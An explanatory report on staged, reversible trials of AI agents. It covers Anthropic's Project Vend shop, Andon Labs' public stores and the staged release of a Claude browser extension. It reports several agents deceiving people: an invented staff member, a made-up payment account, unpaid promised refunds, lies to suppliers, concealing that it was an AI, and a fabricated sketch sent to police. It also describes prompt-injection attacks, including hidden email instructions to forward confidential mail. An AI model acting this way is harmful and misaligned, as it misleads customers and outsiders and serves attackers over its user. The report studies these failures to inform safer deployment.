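# Staged, Reversible Trials of AI Agents in Working Organisations

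## Reversible trials and fail-safe designs: definitions and origins

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as editing files, sending messages or placing orders, with little or no step-by-step instruction. An agent with access to a payment system can send a refund itself, whereas a chatbot that drafts a refund letter leaves the payment to a clerk. Organisations often limit the risk of connecting agents to their live systems by giving them only a few cases or permissions at first, keeping the means to stop them and undo their work, and widening their authority only if the trial goes well.

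A trial of this kind is safe-to-fail, meaning that it is small and reversible enough for people to tolerate its failure and learn from it. Fail-safe design, an older engineering approach, tries to ensure that a foreseen fault puts the system into a condition known to be harmless, called its safe state. For an AI agent, the safe state might be a full stop, a cut connection to its tools, or a handover of the case to a person. A safe-to-fail trial requires less foresight, because the people running it do not have to anticipate each fault as the designer of a fail-safe does, but they must be able to tolerate whatever goes wrong.

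### Fail-safe, and merely robust

The standard example of a fail-safe design is the air brake on a train. Compressed air in a pipe along the whole train holds the brakes off. If a hose bursts or two carriages separate, the pressure drops and the brakes come on, whatever the driver does. The equipment has failed and the passengers may be delayed for hours, but the train has stopped. A fail-safe system can still fail, but its designer has worked out in advance how it will fail, and the protection is only as good as that analysis. The designer of the air brake planned for a loss of pressure, but if the hose bursts because the train is on fire in a tunnel, the brakes will stop the train there, where stopping is dangerous.

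Fitting a thicker hose would improve robustness, because the hose would burst less often, but a burst would have the same result as before. Robustness lowers the probability of a fault, while fail-safe design changes what the fault leads to. An AI agent that makes fewer mistakes than last year's model is more robust. An agent that loses its access to payments whenever its monitoring stops working is fail-safe with respect to that fault only.

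### Levees, and the Maas in July 2021

Flood control uses both approaches. Engineers build a levee to hold back floods up to a design level, often the "100-year flood", which has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any given year. When a larger flood comes over or through the levee, there is more to destroy because the protection encouraged people to build on the flood plain. Helmrich and Chester discuss this as the levee effect in *Reconciling complexity and deep uncertainty in infrastructure design for climate adaptation*. Over fifty years, a modest lifespan for a levee, the chance of at least one flood above the 100-year level is about 40 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), assuming the climate doesn't change.

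Planners of the Dutch scheme Room for the River instead choose land that the river is allowed to flood. *Safe-To-Fail Infrastructure for Resilient Cities under Non-Stationary Climate* (Kim, 2018) describes how they turned farmland near the river at Lent into a planted buffer and parks. People use the parks in dry weather. A flood submerges them, which causes some loss, but the water they hold does not reach houses.

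In July 2021 an extreme storm hit the Maas (Meuse in English). *The 2021 flood event in the Dutch Meuse and tributaries* (Strijker, Asselman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the flow near the Belgian border peaked at about 3,310 cubic metres per second, the highest on record. Two days earlier, the flow had been normal for summer. The storm killed 184 people in Germany and nobody in the Netherlands. *“Safe-to-Fail” Infrastructure* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2021) credited a newly built part of the Dutch scheme, a 1,300-acre natural catchment zone that took in the rising water, with saving an area along the river from destruction.

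That is a fair headline, but the engineers' accounts are more mixed. Strijker and colleagues find that river widening lowered the peak water levels, but also that the flood wave was unusually short, so its peak flattened as it moved downstream. They think this probably played a major role. The Meuse Works, the programme that widened the Maas, also raised and strengthened dikes, according to EURCOLD, a European club of dam engineers. *Performance of flood defences in the Netherlands during the 2021 summer floods* (Koelewijn, Pol and van Schaijk, 2023) reports that the main flood defences did not breach. DW's *Flood-control project prepares the Netherlands for future* (2021) reports that in the village of Neer a flood wall only a few months old held with the water almost at the top. The comparison with Germany is also of limited use, because more rain fell there and the valleys are steeper.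 Dutch authorities also told more than 50,000 people to leave, according to *Lessons learned from Evacuation and Emergency Measures during the Summer 2021 Floods* (2024).

The flood is decent evidence that giving up some land lowers the water level elsewhere, but it does little to show that a country can do without walls.

It also exposed a hazard of widening only part of the river. Strijker and colleagues found that in a stretch the programme had widened little or not at all, the water ran faster than before the works began. The current stripped away the gravel bed and dug holes 3 to 15 metres deep in the sand beneath. Wageningen University & Research's *Summer floods of July 2021 exposed the Meuse’s vulnerability* (2025) reports 16 such pits near the town of Stein and that some places along the river escaped flooding by three centimetres.

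Writers on infrastructure call the levee "fail-safe". Kim defines fail-safe infrastructure as systems that work fully up to a safety threshold and lose all function beyond it, which is close to the opposite of what the brake does. In the brake's sense, a levee is robust but not fail-safe, because it has no safe state to fall back to. The flooded park is closer to the brake, because planners foresaw an overload and arranged for the water to go where it would do little damage. Kim's minor examples of planned failure are drainage pumps that shut down before they overheat and power grids that cut off some load to protect the rest, and many engineers would call both fail-safe. The brake's sense is the useful one for AI agents, since an agent, unlike a levee, can stop. In the older texts, however, "fail-safe" usually refers to barriers like the levee.

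### Where the terms come from

*Fail-Safe vs. Safe-Fail Catastrophes* (Jones, Holling and Peterman, 1975), a working paper for the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, distinguishes two kinds of policy. A fail-safe policy tries to make sure that nothing goes wrong, while a safe-fail policy accepts that something will and tries to limit the harm. The paper credits W.C. Clark with coining the pair of terms at a 1974 meeting on energy.

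Their case rests on a small piece of mathematics. Take a quantity that people care about, x, say the living coral on a reef, and a pressure on it, b, say the number of coral-eating starfish. In the model the resting values of x satisfy

x³ + ax + b = 0,

where a is a negative number that managers may be able to shift. As b rises, x declines gently until b passes a threshold W. Then x drops all at once to a much lower level, and easing b back to just under W does not restore it. The size of the threshold and the size of the drop go together. If h stands for √(−a/3), the threshold is W = 2h³ and the drop is 3h. A manager who makes a more negative moves the threshold further out, so collapse becomes rarer, and the same act lengthens the fall. A system that can take eight times the pressure falls twice as far when it goes.

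Jones and colleagues calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of collapse multiplied by the damage it would do, and find that a higher wall often reduces it, which counts against their argument. The threshold grows with the cube of h and the fall only with h, so a higher wall would increase the expected loss only if damage rose extremely steeply with the size of the collapse. They decline to use expected loss as the criterion, partly because some systems have grown so large that a single collapse would have extraordinary consequences. That position is respectable, but it rests on a judgement about what people can bear, not on a proof. They also warn that real trade-off curves may not follow the model's, so the cube law is best read as an illustration.

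Their remarks on information matter more for trials of AI agents. A collapse shows managers where the threshold was, which they can use next time. They add that this knowledge is worth little if nobody can restore the system afterwards. The whole reason for insisting on reversibility is that people can learn from a failure without intolerable damage only if they can recover from it. For the same reason, they ruled out trial and error with nuclear power plants, since no one could propose building one in the expectation that its failure would fill gaps in knowledge. They suggested combining small, tolerated failures, which keep a system flexible, with conventional fail-safe design for the parts that people know well, monitor and control.

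Thirty years later the phrase had spread to management consultants and city planners, who did not mean quite the same thing by it. Dave Snowden, the consultant who founded the Cynefin Company, applied it to experiments. Snowden and Boone (2025), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, a reprint of their 2007 *Harvard Business Review* article, present the Cynefin framework, which sorts problems by how clearly cause leads to effect. In a simple situation everyone can see the link, and established practice is enough. In a complicated one it takes an expert to find the link. In a complex one people can trace it only in hindsight, and in a chaotic one it keeps shifting, so looking for it is pointless. A fifth category, disorder, covers cases where nobody can tell which of the others applies. They compare a complicated problem to a Ferrari, which a good mechanic can take apart and put back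 together, and a complex one to the Brazilian rainforest. For complex problems they advise managers to probe first with experiments that are safe to fail, then watch what happens, then respond.

According to the Cynefin Co's *Safe-fail probes* (2007), a probe should be small, its outcome must be observable, and the people running it must be able to amplify a good result or dampen a bad one. Snowden adds that the experiment has to be low-risk, but the problem it addresses may be high-risk. For example, a hospital could run a very small trial on a very serious problem.

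The staged trials that organisations run with AI agents borrow only part of Snowden's framework. Snowden wants several probes at once, built on conflicting ideas, and would drop the rule that each probe should have indicators of success and failure fixed beforehand. A company deciding whether to let an agent issue refunds wants those indicators set in advance and in writing. The evidence for the framework is also thin. Snowden and Boone argue largely from anecdotes, including YouTube, eBay and the Post-it Note, all chosen after they had succeeded.

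In urban planning, *From fail-safe to safe-to-fail* (Ahern, 2011) uses "safe-to-fail" in both senses. Borrowing from the planner Frederick Steiner, Ahern describes a safe-to-fail city as one that anticipates failures and keeps them contained and minimal. Here the phrase applies to a finished structure, like the park at Lent. He also recommends piloting new designs as "safe-to-fail" experiments, an idea he takes from Nina-Marie Lister, which applies the phrase to a trial. A trial can be safe to fail even when the thing being tested is not. For example, a company might test an agent on twenty invoices, find no fault, and then release it on twenty thousand with no better means of containing an error than before.

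### Who bears the failure

Kim, Chester and colleagues (2019), in *The Infrastructure Trolley Problem*, objected that earlier writers had presented safe-to-fail as the opposite of fail-safe without defining it or explaining how to apply it. They proposed making the consequences of failure part of the planning. Kim's dissertation, which contains the paper as first submitted, separates the loss of a service (the drain no longer carries the rain away) from the damage that follows (flooded homes, closed businesses, illness). Conventional design concentrates on preventing the loss of service, while safe-to-fail design also plans for the damage. It allows for at least three conditions: the system works, it works partly with the failure contained, or it fails fully with consequences that somebody chose beforehand.

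The title refers to the philosophers' trolley problem, in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley from a track with several people on it to a track with one. A planner who has to choose which fields will flood is in a similar position. As Kim and colleagues put it, some regions become safer at the expense of others, and the planner knows which ones before construction begins. Room for the River dealt with this by consulting local governments, engineers and residents, and Kim and colleagues put the time from start to finish at about ten years.

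A levee also distributes harm, since a breach hurts the people who live near it, but nobody had to approve where it would break. A later paper, *Leveraging SETS Resilience Capabilities for Safe-to-Fail Infrastructure and Climate Change*, by Kim, Carvalhaes and colleagues, similarly argues that conventional design lets officials pass responsibility on to design manuals and climate models, whereas planned failure leaves open how much of it they should carry themselves. The paper also warns that planned failures may make already vulnerable people more vulnerable if the consultation misses them.

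The same question applies to AI agents. A company that tries out an agent on 1 per cent of its customers has decided that any early mistakes will fall on that 1 per cent. It may have picked them at random, or picked the smallest accounts because losing them would hurt it least. Unlike the residents along a Dutch river, these customers may not know they are in the trial.

### The usual ladder for an AI agent

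The usual sequence has five steps. In an offline test, the agent works on recorded or invented cases, with no effect on the outside world. In shadow mode, it runs on live inputs and the organisation records what it would have done, while people or the old system still act. Next, the agent acts for real but behind an approval gate, a point at which it must wait for a person's consent. At this step, every action needs approval. In a canary release, named after the birds that miners carried to warn them of gas, the new version then acts without approval on a small share of real cases, under a rule for stopping. Finally, the agent gets wider authority, in the form of more cases, more kinds of action or larger sums. Between steps there should be a stage gate, a written condition that the trial must meet before the agent gets more cases or more authority. For a refund agent, the condition might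 be 500 cases in shadow mode with no payment to the wrong person and no more than five wrong amounts.

Each step depends on some way of undoing what went wrong, mainly rollback or compensating actions. Rollback restores an earlier version of the software or an earlier state of the data. It works well on a file with a saved copy but cannot undo the effect of an email that a customer has already read. For the email, the organisation needs a compensating action, which offsets the original action without erasing it, such as a correction, an apology or a refund. Compensation never fully restores the earlier situation, since the customer has still read the first message and may have acted on it.

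The last term, blast radius, means how much damage one wrong action can do before anything stops it. A small trial often has a large blast radius. Suppose an agent handles only one support request in a hundred, but does so with a password that can delete the entire customer database. The canary release limits how many chances the agent has to make that mistake, but a single mistake could still delete the whole database. To reduce the blast radius, someone has to change the agent's permissions, either by issuing a password with narrower access or by putting deletion behind an approval gate.

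## An AI shopkeeper in Anthropic's offices

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let an AI agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office as part of an experiment called Project Vend. The agent lost money, mostly by underpricing metal cubes and giving discounts to staff who persuaded it to. The project is a clear example of a failure that an organisation can afford, because the people who set it up limited the damage the agent could do.

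### What the agent controlled

The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for self-checkout. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents, ran it with Anthropic. The agent was a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius. According to Anthropic, it chose the stock, set the prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It could also search the web and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window, the amount of text a model can process at once.

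Andon Labs' staff did the physical work of restocking the fridge and posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent. The agent's email tool could not send real emails, so no outside business could receive a strange order from it.

Some of the limits on spending were only instructions in the prompt, which a model can ignore. The programmer and blogger Willison reproduces part of the prompt in *Project Vend*. In it, Anthropic and Andon Labs told the agent, Claudius, that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero and that it should not order much more than about 30 of each product. Claudius also had no means of paying, so it had to go through a person to buy anything. This approval gate was a firmer limit than the instructions, but it did not cover prices and discounts, which caused much of the trouble.

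### Selling tungsten at a loss

An employee asked, as a joke, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Others wanted one too, and Claudius began quoting prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop took its largest loss when Claudius bought a large batch to sell for less than it had paid. Requiring a person to approve purchases did not prevent this, because the order would have looked plausible and the mistake was in the resale price.

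Employees also talked the agent, Claudius, into offering discount codes, and then into applying them to prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It offered 25 per cent off to Anthropic employees, who made up 99 per cent of its customers by one employee's estimate. A discount of that size loses money on anything marked up by less than a third. When the employee pointed out the problem, Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

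Claudius also missed easy profits. When someone offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15 per six-pack, it replied only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Staff tried almost immediately to order sensitive items and get instructions for making harmful substances, but Claudius refused.

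The oddest failure began on 31 March 2025, when Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service, then claimed to have signed its contract in person at the Simpsons' address from the cartoon. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their goods wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected that a language model cannot wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then recorded an invented meeting with security in which it was told that the whole thing was an April Fool's joke. It then resumed running the shop. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode or how the agent recovered, so nobody could count on it recovering again.

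### Better tools and a lenient boss

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a heavily revised second phase. Claude Sonnet 4.0, and later 4.5, replaced the older model. Claudius got a customer records system, a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item, a web browser, and payment links that let it collect money before ordering. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A separate agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other branded goods. The business added a second machine in San Francisco and one each in New York and London.

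Anthropic also gave Claudius a supervisor, a "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and ruled on financial decisions. After its arrival, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of giveaways by half. Over the whole second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

The supervisor probably deserves less credit than those figures suggest. It tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price rather than part of it. It rejected more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop may have become profitable despite the supervisor. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning. Both ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots.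 Engineers would recognise this as a common-cause failure, in which a backup is little use because whatever breaks the original breaks it too.

Anthropic thinks that compulsory procedures were among the changes that helped most, and that giving Clothius a separate job also helped. These are reasonable guesses, but the trial cannot confirm them, because the models, tools and instructions all changed over the same months, with no clear boundary between phases. Staff had also grown tired of haggling, so discounts may have fallen partly because fewer people asked for them. To separate the causes, Anthropic would have had to change one thing at a time or run different set-ups side by side on its four machines.

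Anthropic also did not require the shop to meet set criteria before expanding. It opened the New York and London shops because employees there felt left out, and joked that a business that couldn't reliably profit from its most popular items might not be ready to go abroad. Expanding without such criteria hardly matters when an agent runs a fridge full of snacks, but it would matter if the agent issued refunds to the public.

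### What still went wrong

An engineer asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 American law, the Onion Futures Act, bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. During a vote on a name for the CEO agent, an employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted the same way. Claudius eventually announced that an employee called Mihir was the actual CEO, and the people running the project had to retake control.

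Anthropic then lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. The Verge Today reports that they got it to give away almost everything, and that it ordered a PlayStation 5 and live fish and tried to order stun guns. The trial cost hundreds of dollars, according to a headline carried by Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It showed Anthropic that an agent that had become profitable among colleagues could still lose almost all its stock to determined strangers.

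### What a simulated shop had missed

Andon Labs had already tested agents on a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each agent $500 and charged it $2 a day to operate a machine with twelve slots. An AI model wrote the suppliers' emails, and a formula calculated how much customers bought. Each product had a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, a price 10 per cent above the reference would cut sales by about 20 per cent. The formula then adjusted for the day, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, and added random noise.

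Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model, finished five runs with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock. A human who played once, for five hours, finished with $844. But Sonnet's lowest result was $476, less than it had started with, and every model had runs that failed. In one, Sonnet treated its orders as delivered when they had not arrived, failed to stock the machine, declared the business closed, and tried to contact the FBI when the daily fee kept coming out of its account.

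That run closely resembles the blue blazer episode. In both, the agent held a false belief about its situation and ended up writing to the authorities, so the simulation had already shown that agents could behave strangely over long runs. It had not revealed the problem with discounts, because its customers were modelled by a formula and could not ask for 25 per cent off or say that everyone else got a free cube. The weakness that cost Claudius the most money was its readiness to please customers, which Anthropic attributes to training models to be helpful, and that could only appear once customers could talk. Probably no one would have thought to write an onion contract into a simulation either.

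Simulations have the advantage that an agent can cheat an imaginary supplier without hurting anyone. The Associated Press's *The barista is human* (2026) reports that in a vending simulation an agent promised customers refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers about competitors' prices. Claudius had little opportunity to do the same to a real firm, because Andon Labs was the office shop's wholesaler. Later vending simulations are broader. According to AI Engineer, Vending-Bench 2 covers a simulated year with supplier negotiations and disruptions, and Vending-Bench Arena makes several agents compete. *AutoVend* (2026), which describes a newer simulation with several sites, notes that final results alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded, which is also true of Project Vend's weekly profits.

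### Shops for the public

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses to the public. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the founders signed a three-year lease for Andon Market, in San Francisco, at $7,500 a month, or $270,000 in all. They gave a Claude-based agent, Luna, $100,000 and a company credit card. In Stockholm an agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, got a café and a budget of just over $21,000. The founders describe both businesses as ways to measure how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold, so a loss would not by itself mean the trial failed.

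The café lost money, though. By May it had taken in about $5,700 and had less than $5,000 of its budget left, according to Associated Press, though much of the money had gone on one-time set-up costs. Mona had ordered 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) also reports an order of 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested to reporters that the agent lost track of earlier orders once they dropped out of its context window (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*).

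The café still struggled with a newer model from OpenAI. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI* (2026), a Vietnamese account of a visit in November, describes an empty food counter. Some pastries had gone unsold over the summer, so Mona had stopped ordering fresh food. Office workers and families came in at lunchtime, found nothing to eat but wrapped chocolate balls, and left. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in. In San Francisco, Luna had $60,000 left of its $100,000 by September, according to Slashdot, which quotes the news site SFGate.

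Anthropic's employees could not have revealed this problem. They worked next to the fridge, found the agent funny and bought tungsten cubes partly for the joke, whereas people passing a café want lunch. The employees were tougher than ordinary customers in one way, since they set out to make the agent misbehave. But they did it for fun and over small sums, and they eventually got bored, which a fraudster making a living from it would not. They also kept correcting the agent. One employee knew about the Onion Futures Act, and another pointed out that Claudius had no authority to hire anyone. A stranger making an illegal contract with the agent might well have kept quiet.

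Staff in the shops still do some of that rescuing. A clerk at Andon Market told *IEEE Spectrum*, in an interview quoted by Slashdot, that it was almost as if he ran the store alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores instructions from Luna, the shop's AI agent, to avoid leaving the shop floor unattended. The shop's results therefore reflect the work of both the agent and its staff. It is also unclear how much Luna decides alone. A post under Luna's name in *On Running a Real Business* lists orders and schedule changes that no human approved first, but SFGate's reporter found that people still had to rubber-stamp its decisions. The agent's description of its own independence is weak evidence, and a single visit by a reporter is only slightly stronger.

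AI agents can also burden outsiders in ways that a refund can't fix. According to Il Sole 24 Ore, Luna told job candidates and suppliers that it was an AI only when pressed, for instance when a candidate asked it to turn on its camera. Mona applied to the Swedish police for an outdoor seating permit with an invented sketch of a street it had never seen. Random Chaos' *AI-run Stockholm cafe wastes supplier and police time, raising experiment ethics*, a summary of Willison's post, treats the burden on outsiders as a more serious problem than the eggs. That seems right, because Anthropic's staff knew they were dealing with an experiment, while a police officer reading a permit application had no reason to think so. Emrah Karakaya, an industrial economist in Stockholm, asked the Associated Press who would be to blame if a customer got food poisoning.

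Andon Labs employs the shop workers itself and guarantees their pay, so they would still receive their wages if the agent went bankrupt (Fortune, 2026). But they can still lose their jobs. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna had written the attendance policy itself but lost track of it, and people at Andon Labs had to remind it. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, thought Andon Labs had more or less led Luna to the decision. Luna then recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview.

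In September 2026 Andon Labs began offering Pion, the platform behind these businesses, to other companies through a waiting list. Agents on Pion get email, a phone, a browser and access to banking, whereas Claudius could not pay for anything or send a real email in the first phase of Project Vend.

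## A browser agent released in stages

Anthropic's employees talked the shop agent into discounts, but it could at least tell that they were customers. An agent that works in a web browser also reads text by strangers, some of whom may want to turn it against its user. Claude for Chrome, later renamed Claude in Chrome, is a Chrome extension that lets Claude read pages, click links, type and fill in forms, using accounts its user is already logged in to. Anthropic gave it to 1,000 subscribers in August 2025 and made it generally available a year later.

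### Prompt injection

A language model receives both the user's request and the contents of a web page as text in its context window, and it has to distinguish instructions from other text. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a page, an email or a document, hoping the agent will follow them as if they came from the user. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to draft replies to meeting requests. One email contains an instruction, in white text the user can't see, to forward every email with the word "confidential" to an outside address. If Claude complies, the user still gets the drafts and has no reason to suspect that emails were forwarded.

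Browsers make the problem worse because any page, advertisement or embedded document can carry an attack, and an attacker who controls the agent can do so much with it. An agent that clicks the wrong button usually does modest, random harm, whereas an attacker chooses the harm and can use the same page against everyone whose agent visits it.

Before the launch, Anthropic tested the agent against 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. According to *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, 23.6 per cent (about 29) succeeded without safeguards and 11.2 per cent (about 14) with them. In one attack that succeeded without safeguards, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked the recipient to delete emails for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted them without asking the user. With the safeguards on, it identified the message as phishing. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types,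 such as form fields invisible to people, the success rate fell from 35.7 per cent to zero.

Willison (2025) called 11.2 per cent "still a catastrophic failure rate". That is fair for the mode Anthropic tested, an experimental "autonomous" setting in which Claude took most steps without asking permission. Anthropic did not recommend that setting. A user who read each permission request would presumably have stopped some of the attacks, but the tests did not measure how many.

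### From 1,000 users to a general release

Anthropic promised to widen access as it developed stronger safety measures, and wanted attack rates "much closer to zero" before a wider release. This condition is a weak stage gate because it has no numerical threshold. The first five dates below come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025) and the last from Anthropic's blog.

| Date | Who had access | What Anthropic published in support |
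|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2025 | 1,000 subscribers to Max, one of its paid plans | The attack rates above, and the need to learn from real browsing |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | New features, including longer tasks |
| 29 September 2025 | Everyone left on the Max waiting list | A new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with fewer errors |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers, as a beta | New attack rates of 1.4 to 2.4 per cent |
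| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans, as a beta | New features, and controls for administrators |
| 26 August 2026 | All paid plans, as a general release | New attack rates of 0 to 0.3 per cent |

The September stages are the hardest to defend. Anthropic multiplied the number of users by ten within three weeks, and its release notes for the expansion list features but no safety results, though it may have had results that it did not publish. At the end of the month it presented Sonnet 4.5 as more reliable, but in its own November test, attacks on both Sonnet 4.5 and the older Sonnet 4 succeeded 13.8 per cent of the time without safeguards.

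The November stage had much better evidence behind it. Anthropic used an automated attacker that combined known techniques and made 100 attempts in each test environment, or about 2,200 to 3,200 for each combination of model and safeguards. Attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0 per cent of the time with no safeguards, 7.6 per cent with those from the August launch and 1.4 per cent with improved ones. The launch safeguards therefore did very little on this test, and almost all of the improvement came from later work. Anthropic cited these gains as a reason for opening the beta, but added that even a 1 per cent rate leaves meaningful risk.

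On the same day, however, Anthropic let users schedule recurring tasks and approve a whole plan at once instead of step by step. Because the agent gained users and authority at the same time, any rise in harm would have been as hard to explain as the office shop's improvement.

### The same model against better attackers

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the pilot's test suite succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore replaced that suite with one of stronger attacks from professional red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. Without safeguards, 3.8 per cent of the new attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded. With all the safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3 per cent succeeded against Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios.

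Anthropic also ran the stronger attacks against Opus 4.5, which had a 1.4 per cent attack success rate in November 2025. The attacks succeeded 16.7 per cent of the time, even with the best safeguards from that month. The two tests used different model settings and grading, but the new grading produces fewer false positives, which should if anything have lowered the rate. Most of the twelvefold difference probably comes from better attacks. The agent that Max subscribers had in November 2025 would therefore have failed against the 2026 attacks about one time in six, and the zero rates measured in August 2026 may not hold against later attacks either.

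The Decoder reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time, down from 5.5 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.8. OpenAI has conceded that nobody may ever fully solve prompt injection.

### Limits that hold when the agent is fooled

Training Claude to recognise attacks makes it harder to fool. Other measures limit what an attacker can do once Claude has been fooled.

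At launch, Anthropic blocked Claude from certain categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content. Even an attacker who had taken control of the agent could not send it to the user's bank if the block covered that bank's site. Users could also grant or withdraw access to individual sites. Claude had to ask for approval before high-risk actions such as publishing, making a purchase or sharing personal data. It buys nothing while it waits for an answer, and a delay is safe for almost any purchase.

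Anthropic's list of actions subject to these gates does not include deleting emails, the harm in its own example. Anthropic also acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* that users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated requests. Approving a plan once avoids the repetition, but the user then consents before Claude has opened the pages that might contain an attack.

Since the general release, an automated check has approved most actions. It compares each action with the user's original request and blocks any that do not match. Acting without step-by-step consent was experimental in the pilot and is now the default, though users can switch back to approving actions themselves. Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* states that Claude still asks a person before certain irreversible or costly actions, such as purchases and sharing personal data. On Enterprise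 plans, the extension stays off until an administrator turns it on, and the administrator can restrict it to approved sites.

When the check detects a mismatch, it fails safe by blocking the action. But if it wrongly decides that a harmful action matches the request, there may be no person left to catch the error.

### What a quiet pilot can show

Releasing the agent to only 1,000 people limited how many could be harmed, but the agent could still do harm in the accounts each user had logged in to. Anthropic tried to limit that harm by asking for testers whose set-ups were not safety-critical or sensitive, and by advising them to keep the agent away from financial, legal and medical sites.

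The same precautions made the pilot less informative about attacks. Instructions hidden on a web page work only if the targeted agent reads them. Only 1,000 of these agents were in use, most by people who had agreed to be careful, so an attacker had little to gain and good reason to wait until the product was popular.

Suppose that ten of the 1,000 pilot users, or one in a hundred, each met an attack during the three weeks before the first expansion. If each attack had an 11.2 per cent chance of succeeding, the chance that all ten failed would be about 30 per cent (0.888¹⁰). An agent with a serious weakness could therefore easily have got through those weeks without an incident, and would certainly have done so if nobody attacked it. Some users might also have missed a successful attack, since an agent that forwards an email may leave no sign of it on the screen.

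Widening the release then changes two things at once. The expected number of successful attacks is

users × attacks met per user × success rate.

As a browser agent gains users, it probably attracts more attackers, and each user then meets more attacks. If the number of users grows a thousandfold and each meets ten times as many attacks, the harm grows ten-thousandfold unless the attacks' success rate falls. A fall from 11.2 to 0.3 per cent would reduce the harm only about 37-fold, even if the two tests that produced those figures were comparable.

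The early stages were probably a little more informative than that. Other companies were also releasing browser agents, so Claude could have run into attacks meant for a rival, and security researchers like to look for flaws in new products. Anthropic lists monitoring of real use among the sources for the library on which it trains Claude, so real use did yield some attacks. The pilot also showed Anthropic how people browse and what they ask for, which internal tests cannot reproduce.

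In November 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic justified the wider release by citing deliberate test attacks on the agent, not a lack of reported attacks. This is the right kind of evidence for this hazard, because an organisation can hire attackers long before criminals take an interest.

### Fourteen days before a model helps build the next

Anthropic also uses its models in its own research, where a flaw in one model could carry over into its successors. The non-profit evaluator METR studied this from inside the company between August and October 2026. According to the summary of the findings in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

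Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at developing later models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced this policy on 30 November 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models that in turn build better ones. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues for a legal speed limit of this kind. He recommends a period of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

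The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a shorter check the company had tried, a 24-hour alignment review before it allowed wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. In November 2026, Amodei disclosed that the company had pushed back the full internal deployment of one frontier model and delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the training delay.

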